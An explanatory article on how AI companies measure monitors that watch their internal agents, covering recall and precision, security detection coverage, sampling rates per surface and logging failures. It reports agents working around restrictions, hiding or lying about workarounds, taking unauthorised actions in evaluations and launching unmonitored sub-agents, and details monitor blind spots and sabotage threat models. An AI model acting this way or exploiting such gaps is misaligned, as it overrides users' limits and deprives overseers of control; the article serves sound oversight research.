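# Measuring the coverage and latency of monitors that watch AI agents

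## How AI agents are monitored and how a monitor's errors are counted

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. The companies that develop these models also use them on their own code and research. Anthropic and OpenAI watch these internal agents with other AI models, called monitors, which read the record of what an agent did and flag anything suspicious for people to examine. A monitor can fail by missing harm or by raising so many false alarms that nobody has time for the real ones. Evaluating a monitor means counting both kinds of error and measuring how much of the agents' activity it reads and how long its alarms take to arrive.

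### What the companies are watching for

In this setting, misalignment is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users want from it. The working definition in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, covers actions that are contrary to the company's written principles for the model or plainly undesirable in some other way, whether or not the model meant harm. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

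By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for research, model training and security work, sometimes with nobody following closely, and on tasks that could take a human specialist hours or days. An agent with this access could leave a hidden weakness in important code, corrupt the data that will train later models, or do deliberately poor work on safety research. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research institute GovAI, uses the last example to explain why companies monitor agents, because a misaligned model might sabotage the effort to understand the risks it poses.

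Monitors have so far found milder behaviour. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports on OpenAI's first five months of monitoring, which covered tens of millions of transcripts, each the record of a single agent session. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff had deliberately provoked the agent as a test. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming. The usual problem was an agent that pursued its task too hard and worked around a restriction it should have respected. OpenAI has since begun to publish such cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

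Monitoring also provides evidence about how a model behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it as one of three sources of such evidence, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Anthropic points out that monitoring has the advantage of observing real internal work, since a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

### From log to response

In a monitoring pipeline, software first records the agent's instructions, its reasoning, each action and each result as the agent works. This record is called the transcript, and later stages cannot recover anything it leaves out.

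In the pipeline that Anthropic described in April 2026, two first-stage monitors read these records, both running on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompts the agent was responding to. It covers a sample of the traffic, plus everything the first monitor flagged. Most flags are harmless, so a second stage filters out common sources of false alarms, discarding 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. A summarising tool then condenses what remains and puts the most worrying actions at the top.

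People get involved only at this point, when researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and report strange behaviour on Anthropic's internal messaging system. Staff there decide how much effort to spend investigating each report. They may undo the damage, look for similar actions elsewhere, patch a security gap or change how the company trains its models. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these investigations work, though it expects them to catch blatant misalignment more reliably than subtle misalignment.

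A transcript can drop out at any of these steps. During internal use, Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the pipeline brought neither to a researcher's attention, probably because the second stage concentrates on the most serious risks. In discussing published figures, GovAI notes more generally that the share of harmful transcripts a first monitor flags can be much higher than the share a person ever sees.

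OpenAI's monitoring has changed quickly. In March 2026, according to Tarre, a monitor built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, gave it a category and a severity level, and passed suspicious cases to people. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers ahead of the human response. The lowest consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal states. Above it are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Extra layers save reviewers time, but each layer that filters cases can also discard a real one.

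### Checking after the action or before it

All of this monitoring is offline, meaning that the review happens after the agent has acted. It suits damage that a company can reverse, but Anthropic calls it unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo. A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs and can stop it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor called auto mode. Without it, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier makes those decisions instead. The system evaluates each proposed action before execution, lets safe ones through and sends ambiguous ones for additional checks (InfoQ, 2026).

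In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports fewer harmful actions under auto mode than under manual approval. Some of the evidence from real use comes from sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, so that evidence excludes any harm the pipeline missed.

Blocking and offline monitors make the same errors, but with different consequences. A false alarm from a blocking monitor immediately halts legitimate work, whereas one from an offline monitor takes up a reviewer's time later. An action that a blocking monitor wrongly allows will run, though an offline monitor may still find it afterwards. That is a good reason to have both, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers. The division between them may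 also change, since OpenAI hopes that faster review will eventually let it check actions before they run.

Two fields offer ways to measure all this. One is detection engineering, the branch of computer security that builds and tests alarms for intrusions. Its practitioners decide which logs to collect, write rules that identify an attacker's behaviour, and revise those rules as attackers change. In *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, Mitropoulos quotes a colleague's modest statement of the goal, to "detect most threats most of the time", and recalls a client who complained of missed detections but had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems.

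AI control, the younger field, is research on keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm. Its researchers test safeguards against a model they assume is trying to defeat those safeguards. *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control* explains that this model should be a strong opponent because safeguards can look robust against easy attacks while their performance against harder ones remains unknown.

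### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

A monitor typically gives each transcript a score for how suspicious it is, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. At or above the threshold, the monitor flags the transcript; below it, nothing happens. Suppose that a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, 10 of them harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
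| Harmful transcripts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless transcripts | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| All transcripts | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Some publications instead report the miss rate, or false-negative rate, which is 100% minus recall, here 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 20 of 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 8 of 28, or about 29%. Even with a false-positive rate of only 2%, reviewers get more than two false alarms for every harmful case flagged, and this ratio gets worse as harmful cases become rarer.

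Precision is the easiest of the three to measure on real work, because people can read the flagged transcripts and judge them. Recall depends on how many of the unflagged transcripts are harmful, and nobody reads all of those. Tarre reported that OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure its miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

A monitor's error count also depends on what "harmful" covers. The cluster jobs were deleted by accident, and Anthropic's threat model leaves out honest mistakes. Yet the company regards the deletions as clear violations of what the user wanted, and would have liked the pipeline to surface them. The second stage made either two errors or none in these cases, depending on whether the person labeling them counts them as harmful.

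Moving the threshold changes all three numbers. If the company raises it in the example above, the monitor might flag 5 of the harmful transcripts and only 4 of the harmless ones, which raises precision to 56% but lowers recall to 50%. If the company lowers it far enough to catch all 10 harmful transcripts, the monitor might also flag 150 harmless ones, for a precision of about 6%. The best setting depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many flags people can read. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, the company needs a monitor that better separates harmful from harmless transcripts.

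Adding a second stage that looks only at what the first stage flagged works much like raising the threshold, because the second stage can remove flags but never add any. Anthropic's own tests of auto mode, as reported by gu-log (2026), show this trade-off. On 10,000 real tool calls (single actions, such as running a command), the first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, or about 850 needless stops. The full pipeline reduced that to 0.4%, or about 40. But the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

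Giving up about a tenth of the catches to eliminate 95% of the false alarms seems a defensible trade for a tool that interrupts people at their work. It would be a worse trade for actions that could do lasting damage. The 17% miss rate is also a rough estimate, since a sample of 52 is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

### What counts as one case

Those auto mode rates are per action, but offline monitoring results are often per transcript, and the same monitor can have very different false-positive rates in the two units. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a harmless transcript of 100 actions has a chance of 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%, of containing at least one false alarm.

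Recall is also higher when counted per transcript than per action. If a harmful plan takes three suspicious actions and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of flagging the transcript. In practice, a monitor that misjudges one step of a task will often misjudge the next in the same way, so the real gap between per-action and per-transcript rates is probably smaller.

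Anthropic's published results use several units. The monitor that reads only the agent's output flagged 72% of completions (single model responses) in a set of artificial reasoning passages. It flagged 96% of conversations in a set from SHADE-Arena, a collection of tests in which an agent has a harmful side task. The unit may explain some of the difference, since a long conversation offers several chances for a flag. The material also explains some of it, because the monitor sometimes did not flag harmful ideas that were raised and then rejected in the artificial reasoning.

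Anthropic counted strategies in an exercise where a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attacked the other monitor. An early version of the monitor scored 5 out of 10 and a later one 7.5. Each strategy counts once, however many transcripts an agent would use it in. A tiny rate can also be misread. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview being dishonest about its workarounds, or trying to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions, which could still mean nearly 200 cases in every hundred million.

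An incident is a larger unit still. One harmful course of action can run through many transcripts, and a company may need only one good flag to start investigating. Anthropic relies on this when it argues that a model that attacked at all would likely attack more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. To support the argument, Anthropic assumes that the model attacks on each of *n* good opportunities independently, with probability *p*. The probability of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls towards 37% as *n* grows. In that limit, the model attacks either never or at least twice in the other 63% of cases.

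However, more than half of that 63% consists of cases with no attack. Among the cases with at least one attack, only about 42% include a second, and that share falls if the model attacks less often. A model that attacked often would give its monitors many chances to catch it, but for a model that attacks very rarely, recall per incident may be little better than recall per transcript.

GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model output that they monitor, the share of planted attacks (harmful cases that testers make on purpose) that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. That list omits false alarms, although they largely determine how much reviewers can read. With false alarms added, the main measures of a monitor are how much of the agents' activity it covers, what share of the harm it catches, how much work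 its false alarms create for reviewers, and how long detection takes.

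## What technique coverage measures in computer security

Security teams usually describe how much they can detect in terms of technique coverage, the share of known attack methods that at least one of their detection rules can recognise. This differs from activity coverage, the share of activity that a monitor reads. A team could read every log it has and still lack a rule for half of the methods attackers use, or it could have a rule for every method but run those rules on only half of its machines.

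### The catalogue and the heatmap

The list of known methods usually comes from ATT&CK, an open catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Its broadest entries are tactics, the aims an attacker has during an intrusion, such as stealing passwords. Each tactic has techniques, the general ways of achieving that aim. MITRE derives the techniques from procedures, the specific things attackers did in real incidents. The 2022 edition for company networks has 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

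A coverage heatmap shows this catalogue as a grid, with a column for each tactic and a cell for each technique. The team colours in the techniques it believes it can detect. In a survey by the security training organisation SANS (2023), 85.6% of respondents used ATT&CK to track coverage.

Some products draw the map automatically. TeskaLabs' *MITRE coverage* (2026) describes such a map, in which a green cell means at least one rule maps to the technique and a darker green means more rules do. Other maps use the same colours for different things.

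### What a green cell can mean

On some maps, green means only that the organisation collects the relevant data. Black Lantern Security's *Mapping Windows Audit Log Settings to MITRE Data Sources for Rabobank-CDC DeTT&CT* explains how to draw such a map from data sources alone, deliberately leaving out data quality and detections. This kind of map is a sensible first step, but it can show far more coverage than a map of detections. eSecurity Planet's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76 Percent of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* describes a study of SIEMs, the central systems that gather an organisation's security logs and run rules on them. The security company CardinalOps found that these systems already collected enough data to cover 94% of techniques but had no detection for 76%.

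Even the 94% may be too high, because a log can lack a field that a rule needs. A SANS article describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes (fingerprints that identify a file), which those logs do not contain. On a SANS scorecard, teams therefore separately rate the quality of their data sources, the visibility those sources give, and their detection coverage.

More often, a green cell means that somebody has labelled a rule with the technique. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts such labels across four collections of rules. It lists 68 rules for the abuse of Windows scheduled tasks, which run a program at a chosen time, and none for many other techniques. Those 68 rules would make the cell very dark green, though many of them might detect the same few signs.

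A labelled rule may also be broken. In *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, Markovic (2026) reports that the security vendor Conifers assessed 14,652 detection rules among its customers and found that 47% of those in the average organisation needed attention. Some contained conditions that could never be true, some relied on data that had stopped arriving, and some searched the wrong table. All of them still appeared on a dashboard as deployed.

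Conifers' 47% also includes duplicate rules and rules that fire too often, so it overstates the share of dead rules. A better estimate is the 13% average from a 2025 CardinalOps study, reported in Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*.

A team can find dead rules by performing the technique on its own systems and checking whether an alarm goes off. A green cell means much more when backed by such a test, but one test covers only one way of performing the technique. SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) examines a rule that looks for the name of one particular command in a Windows log. A test that uses that command will trigger the rule, but the team will learn very little about whether the rule detects other tools that do the same thing. In the strictest sense, a green cell means that the rules fire on most ways of performing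 the technique, and few heatmaps come with evidence for that.

### How real rule sets use the catalogue

In a peer-reviewed 2024 study, *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined whether coverage counted from labels is a sound measure of security. They collected the October 2022 rules of three commercial products (867 from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic), along with 2,195 rules from Sigma, a public collection with hundreds of contributors. For each set, they counted how many of the 191 techniques labelled at least one rule. Carbon Black covered 55%, Splunk 52%, Elastic 48% and Sigma 79%.

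They then removed the rules that the vendors rated as less important. Splunk's coverage fell to 25% and Elastic's to 26% when only rules with a high or critical risk score remained. This score combines the likely damage with the chance that an alert is a real attack. Carbon Black has no risk score, but it rates severity, which covers only the damage, and its high-severity rules still covered 46% of techniques. The share of coverage that comes from lower-rated rules therefore depends on the product and the score, but for Splunk and Elastic about half came from rules whose alerts analysts would probably check last.

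Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any commercial product. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these to work out why, sometimes giving more than one reason for a technique. They found no effective way to detect 21 of them, often because a rule would produce too many false alarms. Thirteen target infrastructure other than the computers these products watch, and eight take place on other people's systems, as when an attacker reads a company's social media. To reach 100%, a vendor would have to add rules that raise too many false alarms or do nothing, so a very high figure could be a bad sign.

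Products often labelled the same threat with different techniques. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a known group of attackers, that at least two products named in their rules. No two products shared a technique label for 19 of these threats, and the labels matched completely for only one. Some disagreement is natural, since one group of attackers does many things and two products may detect different ones.

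But the researchers also found almost identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for the same suspicious use of a standard network tool. Elastic's label implied the attacker was sending commands to the machine, while Splunk's implied the attacker was stealing data. Both readings are reasonable, so which cell the alarm turns green depends on who labels it.

Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining an alert but a poor measure of what a product can detect. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The study shows that the coverage figure is a bad guide to how much these products would miss, but it cannot show the actual amount because it compared labels and did not run attacks.

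### Counting the ways to perform a technique

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since proposed a more demanding measure, which it developed with companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike and described in *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026). It adds a level between the technique, which is broad, and the procedure, which can be as narrow as one group's use of one tool. MITRE calls this level the implementation, a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can create a Windows scheduled task with a command-line program, with the scripting tool PowerShell, from a definition file, or by editing the Registry, the database that holds Windows settings. These routes all produce the same result but leave different traces.

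MITRE built a catalogue of implementations by combining the examples in ATT&CK with Atomic Red Team, a collection of small tests that each imitate an attacker's behaviour. A language model broke each implementation down into its steps and the interactions with the computer that it requires. MITRE then mapped those interactions to the log fields that record them. MITRE's Detection Coverage Calculator software reads a team's rules, identifies the fields they use and works out which implementations the rules could observe.

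Implementation coverage is the fraction of catalogued implementations that at least one rule can detect. In Feffer's example, a technique has eight known implementations and the team's rules detect two, so implementation coverage is 2/8. An ordinary heatmap would show the technique in green. Adding more rules for the same two implementations would make the green darker but leave the score at 2/8.

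This is still different from a technique's recall, which depends on how often attackers use each implementation. If *wᵢ* is the share of attacks that use implementation *i*, and *rᵢ* is the share of those attacks that the rules catch, then recall is the sum of *wᵢrᵢ* over all implementations. A team that always catches two implementations and never catches the other six has a recall of *w*₁ + *w*₂. That equals 25% if attackers use all eight equally often, but it could be 90% if they strongly prefer those two, or close to zero if they avoid them.

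The proposal also rates the quality of each detection, starting with robustness, or how hard it is for an attacker to avoid triggering it. MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), an earlier release of the same project, has five levels of robustness. Detections at the lowest level rely on "ephemeral values", such as a file name, that the attacker can easily change. The next two levels rely on features of a tool, first one the attacker brought and then one already on the system. The fourth level relies on signs that some implementations of the technique must produce, and the fifth on signs inherent in the technique itself.

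The remaining rating is precision, or how well a signal separates malicious activity from normal activity. More robust signals are often less precise. A file name that only one piece of malware uses is precise but fragile. A record that Windows makes whenever anyone creates a scheduled task is hard for an attacker to avoid, but it is less precise because administrators create scheduled tasks too.

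MITRE's precision rating also differs from precision as a measured rate. The calculator takes its ratings from a standard list of scores for log sources and fields, so a rule gets the same rating wherever it runs. The measured rate varies between organisations because it depends on how much harmless activity resembles the attack and how rare attacks are. A team can use the rating to help choose between two rules, but not to predict how many false alarms either will cause.

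*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a companion case study from the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. It found that ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. Virkud and colleagues reached a similar view by comparing labels between vendors. Both MITRE's case study and its field mappings concentrate on Windows, where security teams have unusually detailed public knowledge of the log entries each action produces.

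### What the percentage is a percentage of

Published coverage figures run from 21% to 94%, largely because they count different things and divide by different totals.

| Source | What counts as covered | Out of | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSecurity Planet, on CardinalOps | The organisation collects enough data | All ATT&CK techniques | 94% |
| Help Net Security, on CardinalOps | The SIEM has a detection | All ATT&CK techniques | 21% |
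| Virkud and colleagues | A rule in a commercial product carries the label | 191 techniques | 48–55% |
| Markovic, on Conifers | The organisation has a reliable detection | Techniques relevant to that organisation | 64% |
| Markovic, on Conifers | The organisation has a detection, a search or other visibility | Threats its own intelligence identified | 63% |

Conifers and CardinalOps measured coverage differently, so the threefold difference between their figures does not necessarily mean that the organisations Conifers studied are three times as safe. Conifers left out techniques that were irrelevant to each customer and counted detections in email, cloud and other tools, whereas the CardinalOps figure covers only the SIEM.

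A similar choice would change the results for the commercial products. If a vendor argued that the 53 techniques without a rule in any of the three products were unsuitable for this kind of detection, it could divide by the remaining 138. Carbon Black's coverage would then rise from 55% to 76% with no new rules. Adding techniques to the list can lower coverage. *ATLAS*, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gained 19 techniques in spring 2025, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). An organisation measuring itself against that list could have seen its coverage fall even if its defences had not changed.

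The more serious problem is that the list is incomplete. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the biggest misconception about ATT&CK is that it covers every attack technique. MITRE includes only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified, so new methods can be missing. An undocumented attack is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so a team could score 100% and have no defence against it. Implementation coverage has the same weakness, because the eight implementations in Feffer's example are the ones MITRE identified. If attackers find a ninth, the score stays at 2/8 until somebody adds it.

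Coverage is more useful for finding gaps than for proving their absence, because a green cell is only weak evidence that a team would catch an attack. An empty cell is fairly good evidence that nobody has written a rule for that technique, though a general rule or one with a different label might still fire. The Western Australian Government's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)* uses the catalogue to find gaps, as a high-level self-assessment with a list of the data sources to collect first.

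A short list of likely attacks is also better for setting priorities than the whole catalogue. CardinalOps found that organisations had detections for only 4 of the 10 techniques attackers used most, which is far more useful for deciding what to do next than the overall figure of 21%. MITRE itself warns against treating ATT&CK as a checklist to fill in. Coverage becomes a problem when it is used as a sales figure or a target, because the easiest way to raise it is to add labels.

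### A catalogue for misaligned agents

To measure technique coverage for a monitor of AI agents, a company would need a similar list of the harmful aims an agent might have, the ways it might pursue them and the traces each would leave in a transcript or system log. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) does not provide this because it covers attacks on AI systems.

*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's plan for controlling its internal agents, contains the closest equivalent so far, a list modeled on ATT&CK in which the attacker is a hypothetical AI. The list is called TRAIT&R, short for Taxonomy of Rogue AI Tactics and Routines (Fortune, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, 2026). It divides threats into loss of control, where people can no longer oversee a system; work sabotage, such as deliberately flawed safety research;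 and direct harm, such as the destruction of important assets.

Unlike ATT&CK, which records what attackers have done, TRAIT&R lists what AIs might do. Phuong and colleagues call the threats theoretical and know of no natural case in which an AI coherently pursued such goals. That is a good reason to start the list early, but it also means that nobody can yet estimate how often each entry will occur. A monitor that recognised 80% of the entries might therefore catch nearly all of the misconduct that eventually happens, or very little.

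A catalogue that starts from a hostile agent may also leave out much of what monitors find now. The agents that OpenAI caught working around restrictions were mostly trying too hard to finish a task, and the agent that deleted Anthropic's cluster jobs did so by accident. AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1*, a rival catalogue, starts from cases like these, in which an agent without malice causes harm because it has more capability than its controls allow for. A company that measured the same monitor against both catalogues could get two very different scores.

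No accepted catalogue of misaligned behaviour exists yet. Google DeepMind labels its roadmap version 0.1 and expects it to change. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) finds that existing insider-threat policies and detection programmes have not adapted to AI models inside government agencies.

Even with an agreed list, it would be unclear what counts as covering an entry. A traditional rule looks for specific signs, so a team can inspect it and see roughly what it would catch. An AI monitor can work from a description in ordinary language, which Phuong and colleagues consider one of its advantages. A company could therefore paste an entire catalogue into the monitor's instructions and mark every entry as covered the same day. To find out which entries the monitor recognises, the company would have to test it with planted attacks, using several versions of each.

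Some entries would remain difficult even then. A scheduled task leaves a definite record, but deliberately bad research can look just like an honest mistake. A monitor that flagged every flawed experiment would overwhelm its reviewers.

Google DeepMind (2026) lists coverage, recall and response time as its three main measures of monitoring. Here coverage means activity coverage, the fraction of traffic that the company monitors. A company can calculate this fraction without first agreeing on everything an agent might do wrong.

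## How much of an AI agent's activity a monitor sees

Activity coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor reads. A monitor cannot catch harm in activity it does not read, however many harmful techniques it recognises. Suppose harm is equally likely in every session, and a monitor reads 80% of sessions and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads. Its overall recall is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, but a test that feeds attacks straight to the monitor would give a recall of 90%.

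### Logged, eligible and read

Before a monitor can read a session, software has to log it and the company has to include it in the monitoring system. If the monitor only reads a sample of sessions, the session also has to be in the sample. Published coverage figures can refer to any of these stages. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives METR's estimates of how much of OpenAI's internal traffic was eligible for monitoring in the summer of 2026. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the estimate was 99.2%. For agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its general programming interface, it was between 75% and 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

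That wide range came from a three-week exercise described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had access to OpenAI's internal code and monitor settings and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Estimating the monitored fraction was one of their main aims. If people with this much access could not say whether the unmonitored share was nearer 6% or 25%, a company probably cannot read its own coverage off a dashboard. Codex may be easier to measure because it is a single product, whereas any employee can write a new program that calls a general interface.

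Measured coverage also depends on the unit counted. A company that counts sessions might treat a long session as covered because the monitor read one step of it. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, would include only the part the monitor read. A monitor can also read only some of the content in each step, as with Anthropic's monitor that reads only outputs.

### Coverage by surface at Anthropic

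Anthropic publishes separate sampling rates for different surfaces, the settings in which its agents run. The rates depend largely on the scaffold, which is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and passing back the results. In April 2026 they were as follows:

| Internal activity | Monitor that reads only output | Monitor that also reads prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent scaffolds | All responses with extended thinking | 25% of steps that include an action |
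| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of responses with extended thinking | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No general sample | A further 0.02% |
| Reinforcement learning and most evaluations | Outside the system | Outside the system |

The "all" in the first row refers only to responses in which the model reasoned at length before answering, and only for "most" internal users. Anthropic claimed that the system as a whole covered the majority of agentic use.

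Sampling 25% of actions reaches a larger share of sessions, because most sessions contain many actions. If the monitor samples each action independently, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of reading at least one action in a ten-action session. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is only 2%. Anthropic could therefore say that its prompt-reading monitor covered most prompts from the common scaffolds, even though it sampled a quarter of the actions.

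The last row covers a great deal of activity. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and evaluations test it on large numbers of tasks. Anthropic had separate monitors for reinforcement learning but warned that they might not reliably catch rare incidents. It logged every reinforcement learning session and most evaluation sessions, so staff could investigate later if they had a reason to.

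Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, as quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), kept the same sampling rates but described the coverage more cautiously. It said the system covered "large amounts" of agentic use, where in April it had covered the majority. The 25% rate applied to common coding scaffolds, and the 0.02% sample was not consistent. The company excluded some forms of non-coding use from monitoring, although it logged most of that traffic. It also upgraded the prompt-reading monitor to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8.

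*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that roughly half of agent scaffold tokens reached the prompt-reading monitor. The April claim was about prompts and covered only the most common scaffolds, so the two figures are not comparable, and it is hard to tell whether coverage fell.

A bigger change came on 31 August, after Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) extends offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. The company conceded that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It gave no new sampling rates, so a monitor might read every step in these other forms of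 use or only one in 500.

Anthropic also built real-time classifiers, one for evaluations and a modified version for higher-risk reinforcement learning. The evaluation classifier checks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. Cases like this are why the two kinds of coverage need separate figures, since a surface can go from mostly unread to fully read while its monitor detects only a few kinds of harm.

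Published coverage measurements can also go out of date. Rein and Kaufman note that the exercise at OpenAI assessed the company's system as it existed on and before 21 July 2026 and did not evaluate changes then in progress.

### Weighting coverage by possible harm

A single coverage figure for a whole company can hide a nearly unread surface. Take an invented company whose agents work on three surfaces. The first has 80% of the activity, and the monitor reads all of it. The second has 15%, and the monitor reads a quarter. The third has 5%, and the monitor reads 0.2%. Activity coverage is

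0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.838,

or about 84%. But if an agent does harm only on the third surface, the monitor reads one harmful step in 500. The company could stop monitoring that surface altogether and its coverage would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point.

A more useful figure weights each surface by the harm that could happen there. Harm-weighted coverage is the sum of *hₛcₛ* over all surfaces, where *hₛ* is the share of expected harm on surface *s* and *cₛ* is the share of that surface's activity that the monitor reads. Suppose the company assigns 20% of the expected harm to the first surface, 30% to the second and 50% to the third, where agents work with its most sensitive resources. Harm-weighted coverage is then 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.001, or about 28%, which is the most expected harm the monitor could catch even if it never missed anything it read.

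The company can also use the weights to decide where to read more. Raising the rate on the third surface from 0.2% to 25% would require reading an extra 1.24% of all activity and would lift harm-weighted coverage to 40%. The same amount of extra reading on the second surface would lift it to only 30%. Ordinary activity coverage would rise to 85% in both cases, so a company using only that figure would have no reason to prefer either surface.

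Nobody knows the harm shares, but a company can roughly estimate them from what agents on each surface can reach and how hard the damage would be to undo. If it has no confidence in the estimate, it could list the rates and pay most attention to the lowest rate among surfaces with sensitive access. This is cruder, but it would still expose the problem in the example.

On thezvi's reading of the August report, Anthropic excludes steps in which the agent uses no tools from monitoring, on the theory that they cannot be dangerous. This gives them a weight of zero. A low monitoring rate makes sense because a step without tools cannot delete a file. But thezvi objects that the model could still be planning or trying to persuade the user, and suggests that every output, however harmless it seems, should have a small random chance of review. Anthropic's 0.02% sample of all traffic would come close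 to this if the company applied it consistently.

### Two failures of logging

Weights only help with surfaces the company knows about and records. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed two cases in which it was missing part of the record.

The larger one involved contractors whom Anthropic pays, through outside vendors, to chat with its models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges on the platforms used for this work without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) traces this to a single setting, intended only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags.

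The second effect is more worrying for anyone measuring a monitor. A system that fails to record flags has a flag count of zero, the same as a system with nothing to find. Staff who looked only at the flag count could not have told the two apart.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could review them later. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the human participants had written in that period. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from exercises in which people were deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it depends on how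 well Sonnet 5 recognises such content, and the review took place up to eleven months late.

Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely. That conclusion is reasonable because the company's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk, according to The Next Web. Any coverage figure based on the surfaces in that report would have left the 133 million exchanges out of both the total and the monitored count, so the gap would not have lowered the figure.

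In the other case, Anthropic had no logs to review afterward. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out about the agents when people noticed the jobs were missing.

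Anthropic believes that the agent in this incident meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Because the log is missing, the company lost its chance of an early warning and most of its ability to learn whether the behaviour was misaligned. It had more to work with after two separate accidental deletions during internal use of Mythos Preview, which the first-stage monitor flagged and a later stage dropped. In those cases, the company could read what the agent had done and work out which part of the pipeline had failed.

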